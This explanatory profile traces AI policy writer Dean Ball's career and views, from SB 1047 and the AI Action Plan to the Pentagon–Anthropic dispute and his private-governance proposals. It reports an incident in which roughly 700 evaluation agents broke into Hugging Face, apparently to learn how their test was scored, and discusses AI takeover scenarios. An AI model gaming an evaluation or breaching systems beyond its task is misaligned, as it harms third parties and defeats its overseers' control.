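# Dean Ball at the Foundation for American Innovation: From White House AI Adviser to Independent Policy Writer

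## How did Dean Ball reach the White House, and why did he leave for FAI?

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on artificial intelligence policy. He left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, on August 11, 2025, to become a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center technology policy think tank in Washington. During his roughly four months at OSTP, he drafted most of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's federal AI strategy. He joined the AI company OpenAI on July 6, 2026, and remains a nonresident senior fellow at FAI, an arrangement he described in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*.

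### A late start in AI

According to his *Biography*, Ball earned a history degree from Hamilton College in 2014 and spent the next ten years at policy organizations. Almost none of his work there involved AI. He was deputy director of state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, until 2018. He then directed the Adam Smith Society until 2020, ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and its college scholarship, and managed a program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that produced research for state and local governments on economic development, workforce training and taxes.

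In January 2024 he gave up management for writing and started Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI and government. The switch meant an immediate pay cut, he later wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself*, and he had little more than a hunch that there was something new to say. The same year he became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. He also held a nonresident post at FAI, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball*, an author page from before his time in government, lists both jobs. That earlier post is why the executive director, Zach Graves, was glad to see Ball "rejoin the team" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025).

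FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, originally to hold events where people from Washington and the technology industry could meet. By April 2023 it also had a research staff and a team building software, and Graves and Johnson (2023) explained in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* that the word "network" in its name no longer fit.

That history puts FAI on the tech right, a loose group of technologists, investors and conservatives who favor fast technological progress and light regulation. Its staff has included veterans of older right-wing institutions such as the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, according to InfluenceWatch. Its donors are more mixed. The list in the Foundation for American Innovation's *About* includes the conservative Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, but also the Ethereum Foundation, a cryptocurrency organization,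 and the Hewlett Foundation, which is not a conservative funder. FAI generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree in public, so what Ball wrote there was his own view.

### The fight over SB 1047

Ball became known through the debate over SB 1047, a California bill whose text state senator Scott Wiener published in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, the early draft covered any model trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations, or any that performed as well as a model trained with that much computing in 2024. Developers would have had to show, under penalty of perjury, that such a model lacked any "hazardous capability."

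Legislators softened the bill over the summer. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, described the final version on the podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Ball, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). A developer would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or something comparable. Before training a model, it would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The state attorney general could have sued violators, and employees who reported problems would have had legal protection.

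Ball opposed the bill from early on. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he argued that nobody can guarantee how other people will use a general-purpose tool. He asked whether GPT-4 would have shown a hazardous capability if someone used it to write a phishing email to a wastewater plant. He also doubted that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to vouch, at the risk of jail, that no one would use their computers to commit serious crimes.

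The claim about jail was exaggerated. Under the draft, a developer that failed in its duties faced fines, and perjury applied only to deliberate lies, as *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* pointed out in a reply to Ball. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) also listed the meaning of perjury among the points the bill's opponents had got wrong.

His argument about open-source models holds up better. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine what it can do, and anyone may download and retrain it. Meta, then the most prominent company releasing such models, cannot see what people do with them, so liability for downstream harm would burden it far more than a company that runs its model on its own servers. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball added that software had flourished partly because open-source developers could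 disclaim liability, and he called the bill a light attack on that foundation. Supporters replied that no open model at the time met the threshold. They also exempted open models from the shutdown requirement, which Ball acknowledged. But he was worried about models three or four years away, and he never heard anyone explain how a developer could release those openly under the bill.

He also objected that nobody knew what "reasonable care" or "materially enable" would mean in a field moving this fast. The law would have covered a company with even one employee in California, which he argued made it effectively a national rule. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, he and the economist Tyler Cowen also warned that a new regulator looks for new things to regulate.

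Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Ball had wanted a veto, but Newsom's explanation gave little support to Ball's reasoning. Newsom objected in part that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, which is an argument for more regulation. Ball found the veto message confusing and worried that it pointed toward separate AI rules for dentists, plumbers and every other occupation.

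By then his position had shifted somewhat. On the podcast he praised the late amendment that made developers publish their safety plans, and he thought audits of those plans and whistleblower protections might be worth passing separately. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Nathan Labenz, who never fully agreed with Ball about SB 1047, credits the fight over the bill for Ball's rise and contrasts him with shriller critics who did not adjust their views as the bill changed.

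### Four months at OSTP

Ball told Labenz that he never applied for a government job. A week or two after the November 2024 election, he published an essay on what the next administration should do about AI, and people who expected to join that administration got in touch. Conversations with Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to direct OSTP, led to an offer. The paperwork took months. OSTP has a tiny budget set by Congress, so it borrows many of its staff from other agencies, universities and nonprofits. Ball was also an adviser at the National Science Foundation during his time in government, so OSTP probably brought him in through the foundation. He packed up his office at Mercatus the day the approval came and started at the White House the following Monday, in mid-April 2025.

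Kratsios wanted Ball to lead the drafting of the Action Plan. President Trump had ordered the plan on January 23, with a 180-day deadline, in the executive order that followed his repeal of President Biden's AI policy. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* names Kratsios, the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser, as the official authors. Sriram Krishnan, another senior AI adviser at OSTP, also had a large part in it. Ball calls himself the "primary staff drafter," which seems about right.

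OSTP controls no money and cannot give agencies orders. Ball explained in an exit interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that the office's influence came from controlling the draft. When two agencies want incompatible changes to a document, the person holding the draft decides, and for most of the process that person was Ball.

Ball worked fast, partly because he had done most of the research before he arrived. He also read many of the more than 10,000 public comments that had come in. By late April, two or three weeks into the job, the draft was about 75 percent of the way to the published version. Getting agencies to agree took the next two and a half months. The White House would normally have sent the whole text to every agency with a stake in it. Ball feared leaks and a flood of comments from officials with no stake in a given passage, so he sent each agency only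 the passages that concerned it. He compared the process to 20 or even 40 negotiations running in parallel. White House offices saw the full text about a month before publication, and the agencies saw it only at the very end.

Ball also used a chatbot to prepare for objections to his policy ideas. He described the ideas in general terms and had it play, for example, a veteran government lawyer arguing against them. Staff could not use chatbots on White House computers or feed them draft documents, and Ball says that no AI wrote, edited or saw any of the plan before its release.

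### What is in the plan, and how much of it is Ball's

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. It has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Ball and others usually say it has "more than 90" recommendations. A count of the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives 30 objectives, split 15, 8 and 7 among the pillars, and 103 recommended actions, one of which appears twice.

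Much of it is what one would expect from a Republican administration that wants to build quickly. Agencies are to look for regulations that hold AI back, speed up permits for data centers, and consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is to delete misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. But several items could have come from a list drawn up by AI safety researchers, the people who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it:

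- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is to lead a program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), on methods for controlling AI systems, and on their resistance to attack.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside NIST, is to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.
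- Institutions that take federal research money are to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan calls for enforcement of this, where a voluntary promise would have been the easier course.
- The Commerce Department, with others, is to explore using location-verification features on advanced AI chips to detect smuggling to countries of concern.

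It is hard to say how much of this reflects Ball's own opinions, since the public record does not show who wrote each line. The clearest example of his own views is a recommendation to fund automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. Ball told Labenz he had pushed the idea for a long time, and he had written for Mercatus on automation in materials science. The National Science Foundation has since offered up to $100 million for a network of such labs, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Ball also wanted a section on agriculture but left it out because he had too few proposals he believed in.

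The president made the larger choices. Ball described the goal as American AI dominance, "Period," and said a staffer's job is to carry out the president's wishes even when the staffer thinks he knows better. The plan was also only advice. Trump did not sign it, and Ball stresses that its verbs are "should" and never "shall." Trump made the binding decisions in three executive orders, which he signed the day the plan was released. The orders require agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, set up a program to export American AI, and ease permits for data centers. All the agencies reviewed them through the ordinary process. Export controls on chips were separate because the Commerce Department writes those rules itself. The plan covers how to enforce them but leaves open how strict the limits on AI chips should be.

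### Why he left

Ball resigned 19 days after the plan came out. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that his main reason was doubt that he was the best person to see it carried out. He gave Statecraft the example of the plan's request that the intelligence agencies watch foreign AI projects more closely. Getting them to do so takes years of relationships there more than technical knowledge of language models, and Ball had barely worked with them. His interviewer was not wholly convinced, and asked whether somebody with Ball's knowledge could push through a project like secure data centers for the military from inside. Ball agreed, but still thought the White House was a poor place to work out the details because nobody there has time to develop a new idea.

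That was close to his second reason, that he expected to be more useful outside government. In his newsletter he could publish a half-formed proposal, hear criticism and change his mind the next week. A White House adviser who did the same might upset a trade negotiation or frighten an industry. Before starting, he had written himself a letter warning that he might lose touch with the world outside the building, and he told Labenz that he had felt this happening to some extent. He also had a family reason. The night before his first day at OSTP, he had learned that his wife was pregnant with their first child, and by August the birth was a few months away.

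Ball denied that any policy disagreement or internal rivalry had pushed him out. The public evidence mostly supports him, though much of it consists of the kind remarks people usually make at farewells. Grace Dille of the trade publication MeriTalk quoted Ball's thanks to Sacks and Krishnan, and a message from Kratsios calling the administration lucky to have had him. Ball's return to weekly writing is stronger evidence because it fits his explanation for leaving.

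There is mild evidence on the other side. Within weeks of leaving, Ball told Statecraft that the administration's handling of chip exports could reasonably be criticized, which he had not felt free to say while he worked there. He thought there was a respectable case for selling some advanced chips to China, but that the government owed companies a clear rule about how many they could sell and how advanced those chips could be. He favored a worldwide licensing system. But he was criticizing the policy's execution, and he did not connect the criticism with his departure. Ball later became a much louder critic, and by June 2026 Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government, but that is weak evidence of what he thought in August 2025.

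FAI hired him to work on AI policy and on "novel governance models for emerging technologies." He had already taken up the second subject at Mercatus, where he had begun to argue for private governance, a scheme in which government-licensed private bodies would set standards for AI developers and audit them.

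## What does Ball expect from AI, and what does he fear?

Ball expects AI to reach superintelligence, which he defines as being robustly better than humans in every cognitive domain. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of this happening within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, and guessed that it would happen in five to ten years, or a little later. The host, Rob Wiblin, recorded the interview on September 24, 2025, six weeks after Ball left the White House. Ball also thought AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, without any new kind of model.

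Ball disagreed with two views common among people with forecasts like these: that losing control of AI is the biggest worry, and that governments should act early. Wiblin spent much of the interview trying to find out why.

### Why he doubts that AI will turn on humanity

Ball considered it unlikely, but not impossible, that a model would decide on its own to harm people. One reason is that he thinks intelligence alone can do less than many forecasters suppose. In his view, some problems can't be solved without access to the physical world, however clever the system. He therefore doubts the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligence would be almost godlike and could work out advanced nanotechnology by thought alone.

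Ball expects people to give AI that access, but over decades, because they replace expensive equipment slowly. The United States, for example, does not plan to retire some of its nuclear submarines until the 2050s. Ball guessed that even if the military found a common software system for all its hardware, connecting everything would take 15 or 20 years, perhaps more. He therefore dismisses stories in which AI takes over the world overnight.

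He also asked what an AI would do if it did want power. He argued that violent conquest is expensive and destroys more than it gains, and that the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. In his experience, people are at their smartest when they look for deals that benefit both sides, and he expects the same of smart machines. So he thinks an AI that wanted to gather resources and protect itself would probably create enormous economic value.

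Wiblin answered with a scenario that doesn't require an uprising. In it, militaries hand their decisions to AI because human commanders are too slow to keep up with rivals who have already done so. The AI then controls most of the means of violence, and a coup would be easy. Ball replied that when he was in government, the trouble had been getting the military to use AI at all, and that no democratic leader would have a reason to give up so much control. Wiblin pointed out that a navy could hand over the decisions without replacing any submarines, and that a ruler who wanted to stay in power might like an army that simply follows instructions. Ball granted that autocracies were harder to predict.

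The submarines are a good argument against a takeover next month but a weaker one against a takeover in 2045, and Ball expects superintelligence well before then. The argument also covers only attacks that need a lot of machinery. When Wiblin suggested that friendly AIs with more computing power might contain a rogue one, Ball was doubtful, and he agreed that they might not stop an engineered pandemic. Starting a pandemic does not require control of the armed forces, and might require only a laboratory that fills orders for DNA without checking them. In the same exchange Ball compared rogue AI to nuclear weapons, and argued that treating it as the main threat would imply global governance and surveillance of the world's computing power. He may have been granting his opponents' premise for the sake of argument, but it is hard to maintain both that a rogue AI would lack the means to do great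 harm for decades and that a single one could destroy the world.

The argument from incentives has a bigger gap. Trade is better than conquest only while the other side has something worth buying. If machines come to do all valuable work better than people, people will have little to offer, and Ball fears that future. He partly concedes the point, since he expects AI to become a "meta character" in history, as "the market" is now, with incentives that humans only partly set. He was not sure whether to call that a loss of control.

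### What worries him more

Ball has no such doubts about people using AI to do harm. He had little patience with the reply that the law already holds terrorists liable for any pandemic they start, and joked that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He favors layers of defense: AI developers monitor how customers use their models, DNA suppliers screen orders and buyers, public health agencies constantly sequence samples to catch new pathogens, and manufacturers are prepared to make vaccines. Every layer has gaps. For example, if suppliers screen all orders above 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), a terrorist can order pieces of 49 and join them. But Ball thinks governments normally handle such risks with several imperfect defenses, and that guaranteeing safety would require intolerable intrusion into private life. Many of the same measures would help against a rogue AI, so people who disagree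 about that danger can still agree on a good deal of policy.

Ball's deepest worry is that economic growth may stop making ordinary people better off, which could happen without a terrorist or a rogue machine. Growth has benefited them for most of the history of capitalism, partly because the owners of capital needed workers. Ball told Wiblin that this balance and the modern nation-state both depend on technology, and that AI could upset the balance. He is confident that GDP will be much higher in 2040, but not that human wellbeing and agency will rise with it.

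In the dark version he described, AIs do nearly all the thinking. A few people own the AI companies, and a few politicians fight one another at the top of the government. Some professionals, such as lawyers who appear in court, collect fees because the law still requires a human. Everyone else does things for one another in something like a gift economy. His examples were home healthcare, religious practice and sex work.

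Ball cites the invention of farming as a precedent. He said early farmers seem to have been worse off than the hunter-gatherers before them by measures such as height, bone density and nutrition, while landowners gained power over the people who worked the land. Ball acknowledged that scholars dispute this, but he finds the evidence persuasive. If he is right, a technological revolution can leave most people worse off for a very long time.

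This worry also explains his early defense of open-source models. In public he had mostly argued that they were good for innovation, because people were ready to hear that argument. He told Wiblin that his real motive was the fear that a handful of companies would hold all the power. If OpenAI were ever worth $50 trillion, he said, that would be "a really big problem for us."

### Why he would rather regulate late

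Wiblin found it odd that somebody with these fears opposed most regulation. Ball answered that regulation creates path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. For instance, a law meant to stop rogue AI might eliminate open models and so entrench the companies he worries about. He did not rule out that open models might be a terrible idea, but he thought nobody knew enough yet to decide.

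His best example was continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills on the job, as a person might work out the controls of an unfamiliar construction vehicle. Developers might achieve it by giving a model an enormous working memory, which would require little change to the rules. Or they could let the model rewrite its own weights, and regulators would then face a system that keeps changing after its release. Ball did not want a law that assumed either approach. He also expected AI to transform government, which made him reluctant to extend today's aging institutions to cover it. He would bet on his forecasts in financial markets, but he did not think being 60 or 70 percent sure of them was enough to justify imposing them on everyone else.

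Wiblin objected that rules take time to write, so a government that waits until it can see the danger may act too late. He argued that early rules would let officials learn from their mistakes, and that the technology would keep changing however long they waited. Ball allowed exceptions for threats that are already well defined. Quantum computers, for example, could break existing encryption, so he thought governments were right to set new standards before anyone builds one that can. He put some work on biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same category.

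He had also changed his mind quickly. About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Ball concluded that superhuman mathematics or coding was within sight. That was part of why he supported SB 53, California's narrower successor to the bill. He noted that no catastrophe had occurred in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is true, but a year without such a catastrophe is little evidence about the risk of waiting another five years.

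Path dependence is also a reason not to wait, because markets can lock a society into a path without any legislation. Ball himself cited South Korea as a warning about concentrated wealth, saying that some 30 families there own companies that account for about 60 percent of GDP. The agricultural revolution also happened without a regulator imposing it. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but people who have lost their bargaining power may be unable to regain it. The argument therefore supports both rules that are easy to reverse and early action against changes that are hard to reverse.

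Ball said much more about reversible rules, such as making companies publish their safety plans, than about irreversible shifts in power. When Wiblin asked whether humanity should take control, Ball cited Friedrich Hayek and Michael Oakeshott, two philosophers who thought a free society has no set goal and nobody directing it. He then admitted that if everyone shared this attitude, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

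### When AI does the AI research

In the interview, Ball had expected AI to speed up its own development, but within limits. Models did not pursue big ideas of their own over weeks or months, computing power was scarce, and he thought researchers had already found many of the easy improvements. He disagreed on this last point with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects automated research to lead rapidly to superintelligence.

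By February 2026 Ball's tone was more urgent. His *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* opens by claiming that America's leading AI companies had begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering. OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years.

How much automation would speed up AI research depends on how many improvements remain to be found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that human researchers make each unit of computing power about four times as productive every year. Ball imagined a company with 1,000 researchers, 800 of them refining existing methods and 200 looking for new ones. If gains grew in proportion to staff, ten times as many researchers would turn a fourfold yearly improvement into a fortyfold one. He thought that unlikely.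 Automation might only double the rate, or raise it by a fifth, and in the bleakest case it would find the same improvements that humans would have found, only sooner. The 200 would also benefit, since each could test ideas with many assistants, but managers would still have to compete for computing power.

Ball compared the possible outcomes to a Bugatti that drives past at 300 miles an hour instead of 200, which a bystander might hardly notice, and a Bugatti that has taught itself to fly. Even in his cautious scenario, noticeably better models might arrive every month or two instead of every three or four. In the most dramatic one, superintelligence would follow within months, or at most a couple of years, of automated research starting in earnest. He thought both were possible and expected something in between. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, replied that the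 speedup so far was probably below 50 percent, and that the explosion would begin only around full automation, probably still some years away.

Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* asks surprisingly little of policymakers. No law required special tests for AI systems built by other AI systems, and Ball did not want one yet, because he doubted that officials could write standards that would do more good than harm. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act already made large developers document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. He was bothered that nobody checked whether the developers did what they said, as if Walmart had to publish its accounts but no auditor checked them.

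A dispute that month over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex illustrated his point. OpenAI said the model had helped to build itself, and within a day of its release a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. Ball took no side because he was advising an organization preparing a report on the law, but he observed that there was no institution both sides trusted to settle the matter. He wanted private verification bodies, under federal oversight, to check that developers keep their promises and to tell the government how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security. He disclosed that he advised several organizations in this field and held a small stake in one of them, an AI insurance startup.

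Such a verifier can establish that a company follows its plan, but not that the plan is any good. These bodies could also come too late in Ball's own most dramatic scenario, since he thought the time for them would be the next year or two.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Ball had written mostly about the power of companies until a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned his attention to the state. In 2024 the Biden administration agreed to use Claude on classified systems. The contract barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons, which find, track and kill a target with no human involved. In July 2025 the Trump administration expanded the deal to as much as $200 million and kept both limits. Ball worked for the administration at the time, though not on this contract.

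He told the economist Russ Roberts the rest of the story in an EconTalk interview (Hoover Institution, 2026). In the fall of 2025 a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, reviewed the contract and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful use." Anthropic dropped many other restrictions but refused to drop those two. The Pentagon then threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the model.

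In late February 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could have "any commercial relations" with Anthropic. The formal designation about a week later was much narrower, barring contractors only from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement in principle with the Pentagon, which, according to Ball, relied on technical safeguards instead of Anthropic's red lines.

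The surveillance that Anthropic fought over was already legal. Ball explained that weather apps and other services sell data on where people go, and that agencies can buy it without this legally counting as surveillance. Most people have been protected because no agency has enough analysts to study them all. AI removes that limit, and Ball agreed with Anthropic that the law did not yet account for this.

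Ball began *Clawed*, published on March 2, with the death of his father, and called the affair a death rattle of the American republic. He accepted that a private company probably should not set military policy through a contract. But military contracts routinely restrict how the buyer may use a product, and two administrations had agreed to these restrictions. If the Pentagon no longer liked them, it could have canceled the contract and told its contractors not to accept similar terms from their suppliers. Instead it tried to punish Anthropic for saying no. Hegseth's version of the punishment would have cut the company off from chips and cloud computing. Ball called it an announcement of "corporate murder," though he doubted that Hegseth had the legal power to carry it out. He saw no difference in principle between this and the military demanding everybody's search data from Google and threatening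 the company if it refused. Most of Trump's loyal supporters applauded the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*, so Ball's criticism was conspicuous coming from a Republican who had just worked for Trump.

The government had a better case than the tone of *Clawed* suggests. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to defend the country. Officials feared that the company might withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation, or that its restrictions would reach the military through contractors whose products ran on Claude. Ball reported both fears fairly. If Anthropic held to its limits, his own remedy would also have kept it out of contractors' classified work. The formal designation went further, since it also covered unclassified contracts and put an American company in the same category as Huawei. But the two policies differ much less than the phrase "corporate murder"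 implies.

Ball's objection to the threat still stands. Any company that does business with the government now has to wonder what will happen if it refuses a change of terms. Ball also told Roberts that senior officials kept bringing up Anthropic's supposedly liberal politics, and that if politics was the motive, the designation infringed on free speech as well as property.

The courts have since ruled both ways. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2-1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court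 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

### The same fear, from inside OpenAI

Toward the end of *Clawed*, Ball warned readers not to assume that democratic control of AI means government control. He gave a fuller reason in August in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay for a new OpenAI blog that carried a note saying the views were his own. Ball (2026) argued that rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers, clerks and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could replace the clerks, and the output of data centers could replace wages as a source of revenue. Citizens might still vote but have no real say. This extends his 2025 worry about workers and owners to citizens and the state, and he now called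 this kind of risk the largest and most serious in the long run.

His remedy comes from James Madison, who wanted to set powers against one another so that none could dominate. Spreading AI as widely as possible would not be enough, because a world in which any malicious person can easily kill thousands is also out of balance. Ball wanted people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, but with a way to trace an AI's high-stakes actions to a responsible human or organization. He admitted that his principles conflict and left the details for later. He also wrote that no single company should control the economy, but he described the danger from governments in far more detail than the danger from companies like his new employer.

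In the essay, Ball also shifts his view of rogue AI somewhat. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Ball took the incident as proof that agents can go beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways nobody authorized. The incident is also some evidence against his theory that smart machines would rather trade, because the agents broke in to get what they wanted and offered nothing in return. It does not refute his 2025 forecast, since the agents showed no general wish to harm people.

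In October he gave a lecture at Harvard, which he adapted for the same blog, again as his own view. The title, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), refers to a belief he attributes to the AI industry, that machines will end up running companies and governments because they will be better at it. He said people hold this belief because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. "I despise the silent consensus," he told the audience, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

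Ball pointed to the job market. He argued that if somebody had described today's AI to a believer five or ten years ago, the believer would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair criticism of the forecasters' timing, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do everything better. Ball acknowledged that he might be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window."

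## What rules for AI companies has he proposed?

In 2025 Ball proposed a market of private regulators for AI developers, argued that laws should target large companies rather than large models, and drafted a federal bill. He wrote the first two proposals before he joined the White House and the bill after he left. In between, he went from wanting to restrict lawsuits to deciding to rely on them.

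### Private regulators and a legal shield

Tort liability is the default way American law deals with harm from AI. It lets people seek compensation in court from anyone who wrongfully harms them. In early 2025 Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that tort liability was among the most severe risks to AI innovation, although a year earlier he would not have considered it a major one. He worried that a developer that discovered a rare but terrible danger would have a motive to keep quiet, so that it could later argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

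He gave more reasons that April in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first real standards for AI, in whatever order cases arrived. Plaintiffs would sue the company with the most money, which would often be the model's developer, even if someone else was more to blame. He also compared AI to the telephone. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by phone, they can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will become the same kind of basic infrastructure.

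A phone company does not listen for fraud, but many AI developers can monitor what customers do with their models and train the models to refuse, which weakens the comparison. Ball himself lists usage monitoring among the safeguards that a good system should encourage. The comparison fits open models better, because their developers can't see how people use them.

His alternative borrows from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would write its own safety and security standards. Developers could join one or stay out. Those that joined would be audited every year and in return would get a safe harbor, which protects them from certain lawsuits. The newsletter version protected certified developers from all tort liability in the state. The April paper narrowed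 this to liability for harm that other people cause by misusing a model.

A developer could lose the protection in three ways:

- The private body could withdraw it for breaking the standards.
- It would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- The commission could revoke the private body's own license for negligence, and then every developer it had certified would lose protection at once.

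Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to pose as a retired teacher's bank and takes $40,000 from her. Today she can sue the swindler, if he can be found. She can also sue the chatbot's developer for negligence, but she must prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a developer that had done all the standard testing would probably not be liable for such a scam, even if its engineers knew that users could get around the safeguards.

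Under Ball's scheme, she could still sue the swindler. But if the developer held a certificate, it would not be liable to her for ordinary negligence. She could still bring any claim she had under a statute, such as a consumer protection law. The safe harbor would not apply if the developer had been grossly negligent, perhaps by ignoring months of warnings about this fraud. It also would not apply if the model had escaped during testing and robbed her on its own, because no customer would have misused it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was close to this last case, and a certificate would probably not have shielded OpenAI.

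The safe harbor would mainly change the outcome for developers that were careless but not grossly careless. A careful developer would probably have won in court anyway, though the safe harbor would spare it the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

### The objections

Critics developed their objections most fully in California, where state senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, a bill along the same lines. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Ball wrote that he had no part in drafting or reviewing any legislation.

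California Senate Judiciary Committee staff argued in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, that the bill would weaken the incentive to be careful. Once certified, a company would have little financial reason to look for new dangers that the standards did not mention. Certifying bodies would compete for customers and could attract them most easily by lowering the standards. Injured people would have to bear losses that were not their fault.

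The bill deserved this criticism more than Ball's paper did. It protected both the developer of a certified system and everyone who used it, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Staff gave the example of a company that noticed serious problems with a certified driving system but put it on the road anyway, where it killed a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued anyone. Ball's paper excludes self-driving cars and does not protect reckless developers.

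Ball relies on the threat of collective punishment to discourage lenient certifiers. If a certifier loses its license, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, so a careful company would avoid a lax certifier in case another client caused a disaster. This might work while the certifiers are small. But if most of the industry had signed up with one lax body, a government might hesitate to revoke its license and expose all those companies to lawsuits. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, which weakens the threat.

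He was also willing to weaken the shield. Lawmakers could limit it to incidents that cause less than a set amount of damage, such as $500 million. Or they could replace it with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care until the victim shows otherwise. He warned that some companies might then decline to join.

His proposal does the least for uncompensated victims. He points out that only about half the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for people injured by vaccines. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his proposal does not include one. If the swindler has spent the teacher's $40,000, she gets nothing, and revoking the certifier's license would not by itself pay her back.

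Weil would move the law in the opposite direction, toward strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. The law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers this way. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe, so following the best available practice may not be enough. This is a problem for any certificate, because the certifier can only check for precautions that somebody has already thought of.

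### What California enacted

SB 813 became law, but without the legal protection meant to get developers to join. At the April 2025 hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the near-total immunity with a rebuttable presumption. By January 2026 he had rewritten the bill around a proposed state commission and dropped the presumption. The final version passed the Assembly 67-6 and the Senate 39-0 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

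The text of *SB 813* on CalMatters (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one, but if they do, the payment can't depend on the result. In a later lawsuit, the fact that a developer went through an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

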